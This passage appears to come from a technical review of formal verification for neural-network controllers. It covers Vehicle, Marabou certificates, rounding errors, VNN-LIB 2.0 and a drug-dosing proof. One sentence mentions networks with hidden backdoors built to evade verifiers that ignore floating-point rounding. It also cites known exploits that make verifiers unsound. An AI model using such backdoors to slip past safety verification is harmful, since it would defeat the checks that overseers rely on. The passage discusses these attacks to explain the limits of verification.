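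For the export to ITPs, Daggitt and colleagues have proved only the 2026 soundness theorem, which assumes that the type checker and the simplification steps are correct. The theorem covers the export only up to an intermediate language that all four exports share, not the 720 to 981 lines of compiler code per ITP that turn this language into the final text.

Marabou is too large and complex for anyone to prove the whole program correct. The alternative is a proof certificate, a record of why a particular answer is right. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the user can check it by running the network, but it is harder to provide evidence that no counterexample exists.

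*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small network. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1. It has two ReLU nodes, a = ReLU(2x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x2 − x1), and its output is y = 2b − a. The query is whether y can lie between 4 and 5. The input limits mean that a is at least 0 and b is at most 1. The output equation requires 2b − a − y = 0, but when y is at least 4, the left side is at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2, so the query has no solution.

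In a larger network, reaching the contradiction may require multiplying many equations by suitable numbers and adding them up. Finding the multipliers is hard, but checking them takes only simple arithmetic. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a list of linear constraints has no solution. Marabou splits ReLU nodes into cases, so its certificate is a tree of cases with a contradiction at the end of every branch.

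The first checker for these certificates was a C++ program that used rounded arithmetic, which raised the same doubts as Marabou. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra with exact arithmetic and proved the core reasoning correct, including its use of the Farkas lemma. Their proofs for the rest of the program, such as the code that checks whether the cases cover every possibility, are incomplete. The new checker is more reliable than the C++ version but less able to handle large proofs.

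Vehicle does not use certificates yet. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) lists adding certificate checkers to Vehicle as a next step, and Daggitt and colleagues still listed it as future work in 2026. They suggest that an Isabelle user could replace the unspecified controller with the actual network and an imported proof, so that Isabelle would check everything. This may work only for small networks, because it would bring the network's weights back into the ITP, which Vehicle was designed to avoid.

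*TorchLean* accepts that drawback and keeps the network inside Lean. It checks certificates from outside verifiers against the same definition it uses to run the network. The proofs do not cover the fast GPU routines it can call.

### Exact proofs about rounded arithmetic

Vehicle specifications use exact numbers, but most networks compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In 2022 Daggitt and colleagues acknowledged that this mismatch "compromises soundness" and hoped to add floating-point types to the language.

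*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives a simple example of how rounding can make a result wrong. The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. A computer that uses the common 64-bit floating-point format and rounds down gets 0 if it adds first, because the format has no room for the last binary digit of 2⁵³ + 1. If it subtracts first, it gets 1.

A network node could perform this sum. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would conclude that the node always outputs 1, but on the real machine it outputs 0, which changes how the rest of the network behaves. This is a practical security problem, because Zombori and others, as described by Cordeiro and colleagues, built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found efficient ways to produce examples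 that prove two verifiers unsound. A verifier can also make the opposite error and report a counterexample that does not exist on the real machine.

In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding is likely to matter only when an output is very close to its limit. For the car, a team could use Marabou to prove a limit of 1.24 instead of 1.25, which would leave 0.01 for rounding. They would still have to prove that the controller's total rounding error stays below 0.01.

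Such a proof is difficult because an ONNX file does not specify the order in which a computer adds numbers. Parallel hardware may change the order, and some software chooses between several algorithms while it runs. The same file can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines. Vehicle uses a hash to check that the file is unchanged, but this check cannot detect differences in the arithmetic.

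One possible solution is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. General software verifiers can do this in principle, but the results in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) are discouraging. In its basic configuration, the verifier ESBMC solved 162 of 912 test problems, gave no incorrect results, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another verifier, CBMC, solved 371 but reported violations in 121 cases where there were none.

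The rounding problem remains open, though users can now at least state which arithmetic they mean. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version of the common query format for neural network verifiers. Each query must declare its number type, such as `float32` for 32-bit floating-point numbers. A user who declares `real` allows the verifier to assume exact arithmetic and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. This seems a sensible compromise, since a strict rule would have excluded many existing verifiers.

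### Properties that use a network more than once

In 2022 a Marabou query could apply only one network, and only once. It therefore could not express the requirement that an output never falls as an input rises, or compare two networks. For example, engineers who train a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher" may want to prove that |student(x) − teacher(x)| ≤ ε for every x.

Daggitt and colleagues pointed out that only the query format prevented Marabou from handling properties that apply a network more than once, because Marabou itself works with variables and constraints rather than networks. They proposed ordering the applications and numbering all the variables in sequence. If a network has one input and one output, its first application uses x0 and y0 and its second uses x1 and y1. A violation of "the output never falls as the input rises" is then x0 ≤ x1 together with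 y0 > y1. Vehicle's compiler produced queries in this form before Marabou could read them.

Others worked around the limit by merging several networks into one ONNX file. But then the file they verified was not the one they deployed, and the verifier could not reuse its analysis of one copy of a network for the other.

The 2022 paper ended with an appeal for a common format. VNN-LIB already existed, but Daggitt and colleagues thought it needed much more work. Version 1.0 became the standard in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, although it had no formally defined syntax and verifiers implemented incompatible variants. It also allowed only one network per query. Version 2.0, which Roy and colleagues published in May 2026, removes that limit. Apart from a line giving the version number, a query for a violation of "never falls" could look like this:

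```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1])
  (declare-output B float32 [1]))
(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [1])
  (declare-output D float32 [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The `equal-to` line marks both declarations as referring to the same network, so the verifier can share deductions between them. The user writes `isomorphic-to` for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as versions before and after retraining.

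The new standard, VNN-LIB 2.0, has a formal semantics, which its designers defined in Agda. ONNX has none, so the standard lists what a network format must define, such as its number types and the function each network computes, and leaves the details to be defined separately for each version of ONNX. Someone will still have to supply those details for any future proof about a verifier.

By May 2026 the teams behind several leading verifiers had committed to the new format, and the 2026 competition was due to use it. A verifier may still reject queries with several networks, so the standard lets people state these properties but doesn't guarantee that a given tool can check them.

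### Specifications that Vehicle still rejects

Vehicle still rejects properties that mix "for all" and "there exists", as it did in 2022. One such property is that for every correction between −1 and 1, there exists a pair of sensor readings that makes the controller output it. Negating this gives the claim that there exists a correction that no pair of readings produces, so the verifier would still have to reason about all readings, which a Marabou query cannot express. VNN-LIB 2.0 does not help, because its queries contain no quantifiers.

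The error messages have improved, however. Some Vehicle specifications are over 300 lines long, and a user may not see where a property mixes the two quantifiers. Using a method that the Vehicle team published in 2023, the compiler reruns its type checker with special rules to construct a proof that the property mixes them, then turns this proof into an explanation for the user. It does the same for non-linear properties, which Marabou cannot handle.

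Other verifiers can handle some non-linear properties. According to Daggitt and colleagues, Vehicle's language already supports such properties, but in 2026 these verifiers did not yet accept VNN-LIB 2.0, which Vehicle needs to connect to them.

### From metres to scaled inputs

Networks learn best from inputs in a small, standard range, so engineers usually scale measurements first, a conversion called an embedding. In the 2022 car example, the network received its readings directly, without an embedding. When inputs are scaled, the proof about the car uses metres while the verifier works on scaled numbers, and somebody has to connect the two. Daggitt and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap.

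In their 2025 version of the car, the scaling x = (p + 4)/8 maps readings from −4 to 4 metres onto 0 to 1. To produce the queries, the compiler reverses this formula and substitutes p = 8x − 4 everywhere. For the violation in the first query, the steps are:

y0 + 2p0 − p1 ≤ −1.25
y0 + 2(8x0 − 4) − (8x1 − 4) ≤ −1.25
16x0 − 8x1 + y0 − 4 ≤ −1.25
16x0 − 8x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75

The same steps turn the other query, for a sum of at least 1.25, into 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 ≥ 5.25. An engineer would struggle to tell from these numbers alone that they concern a car on a road 6 metres wide. With Vehicle, the engineer writes the scaling as a function in the specification, and Vehicle converts any counterexample Marabou finds back to metres.

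This works well for simple scaling but less well for inputs that can take only a few values. Suppose a network represents "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. A specification can require the input to be exactly 0 or exactly 1, but each such choice makes verification much slower. The usual shortcut is to allow any value from 0 to 1. The network must then also satisfy the specification for meaningless inputs such as 0.97, and may fail verification because of them.

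The scaling must also be the same everywhere, and the Rocq module printed in the 2026 paper appears to contain an error. Its scaling function is, in effect, x + 4 / 8, which adds 0.5 to the reading under the usual order of operations. The Agda module from the same specification correctly uses (x + 4) / 8. The missing brackets may be only a misprint, but if the compiler really omits them, Rocq's lemma describes the network's behaviour on different inputs from those Marabou checked. The proof about the car would probably still pass, because it treats the scaling and the network as one controller. The 2026 soundness theorem would not rule out such an error if it arose in the last stage of the export.

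### Training from the specification

Training a network from the specification was future work in February 2022, and Vehicle now supports it. The compiler turns the true-or-false specification into a number that measures how badly a network violates it. For the car, a simple measure would be how far the sum in the lemma exceeds 1.25, so a sum of 1.5 would give a penalty of 0.25 and a sum of 1 would give none. Training software samples sensor readings and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty. Vehicle offers five published translation methods, which differ in how they turn words such as "and" into arithmetic.

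A low penalty does not guarantee that the network satisfies the specification, because the samples cover only some of the possible readings. The network must still pass Marabou's check. Cordeiro and colleagues note that some other training methods give stronger guarantees, but usually for a narrower range of properties.

### More theorem provers and a drug-dosing proof

The 2022 paper suggested that other ITPs would be easy to add. Daggitt and colleagues have since proved the car theorem in all four ITPs that Vehicle now supports. KeYmaera X, which the paper singled out as an interesting target, is not among them.

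The choice of ITP matters because ITPs have different mathematical libraries. Agda's standard library has no standard version of the real numbers, so Vehicle exports them as fractions. This is sound only if the network doesn't use functions such as tanh, whose values are generally not fractions. Rocq has extensive libraries for real numbers and calculus, which the team used for a harder problem than the car.

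In this example, a network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Its five inputs are the current concentration of the drug in the patient's blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The system property is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, no matter how many doses the patient receives. Time is continuous in this example, whereas the car model advances in steps.

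The model treats the body as a single volume of blood, V. After a dose D, the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D·ka / (V(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)),

where ka and ke describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises to a peak at t = ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke) and then falls. The lemma about the network says that the concentration just before a dose, plus the peak that the new dose will cause, must not exceed the limit.

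The proof is by induction on the number of doses. It assumes that the time between doses is at least the time a dose takes to peak, so every earlier dose is already declining when a new one arrives. From then on, the old doses contribute no more than they did at that moment, and the new dose contributes no more than its peak. By the lemma, the sum of these two amounts is within the limit.

The exponentials in the formula are generally irrational, and Vehicle cannot pass them to Marabou, so the specification uses fractions just above and below them. Rocq proves that the true values lie in between. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose ITP that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely.

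The network is small, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes. The team trained it with Vehicle on simulated data to show that a network could meet the specification, and Marabou verified it. The proof assumes that the network receives the exact concentration, without the measurement error that the car example allows for, and that the patient's other four measurements stay constant throughout the treatment. The property sets no minimum for the treatment's effect, so a network that gave almost no antibiotic would pass.

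The printed example is also easier than the general problem. It uses ka = 4.5, ke = 3.5, V = 10, a limit of 30 and an interval of 2 between doses, all without units. With these values, a dose peaks after about 0.25 time units, and less than 1% of that peak remains when the next dose is due, so the drug hardly accumulates. The Rocq argument also covers other values, but Marabou would have to check the network again for a patient whose values differ.

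The printed Rocq module also differs slightly from the theorem. The team changed the properties because of how Marabou handles strict inequalities. In the module, the dose must always be above 0, and must be below 0.001 when the concentration is between 99% and 100% of the limit. At exactly 30, even the smallest permitted dose takes the concentration over the limit. The excess is at most about a millionth of the limit, which has no medical importance, but the theorem's condition allows no excess. Daggitt and colleagues say that the original properties are sufficient for the theorem, but do not explain how the changed ones are.

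### Tasks without a clear specification

All of these improvements depend on someone specifying what the network must do. That is possible for a car's position or a drug's concentration, which have units and safe limits. Daggitt and colleagues concede that Vehicle is hard to apply to language and vision, where nobody has a precise definition of a correct answer, such as which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

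Even the range of inputs is difficult to specify. A vision network only needs to work on images that a camera might produce, but these are a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values and have no exact mathematical description. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the most common approach is to allow small changes to each training image. Vehicle can express this by linking a specification to a dataset, but the resulting proof covers only images close to those in the dataset.
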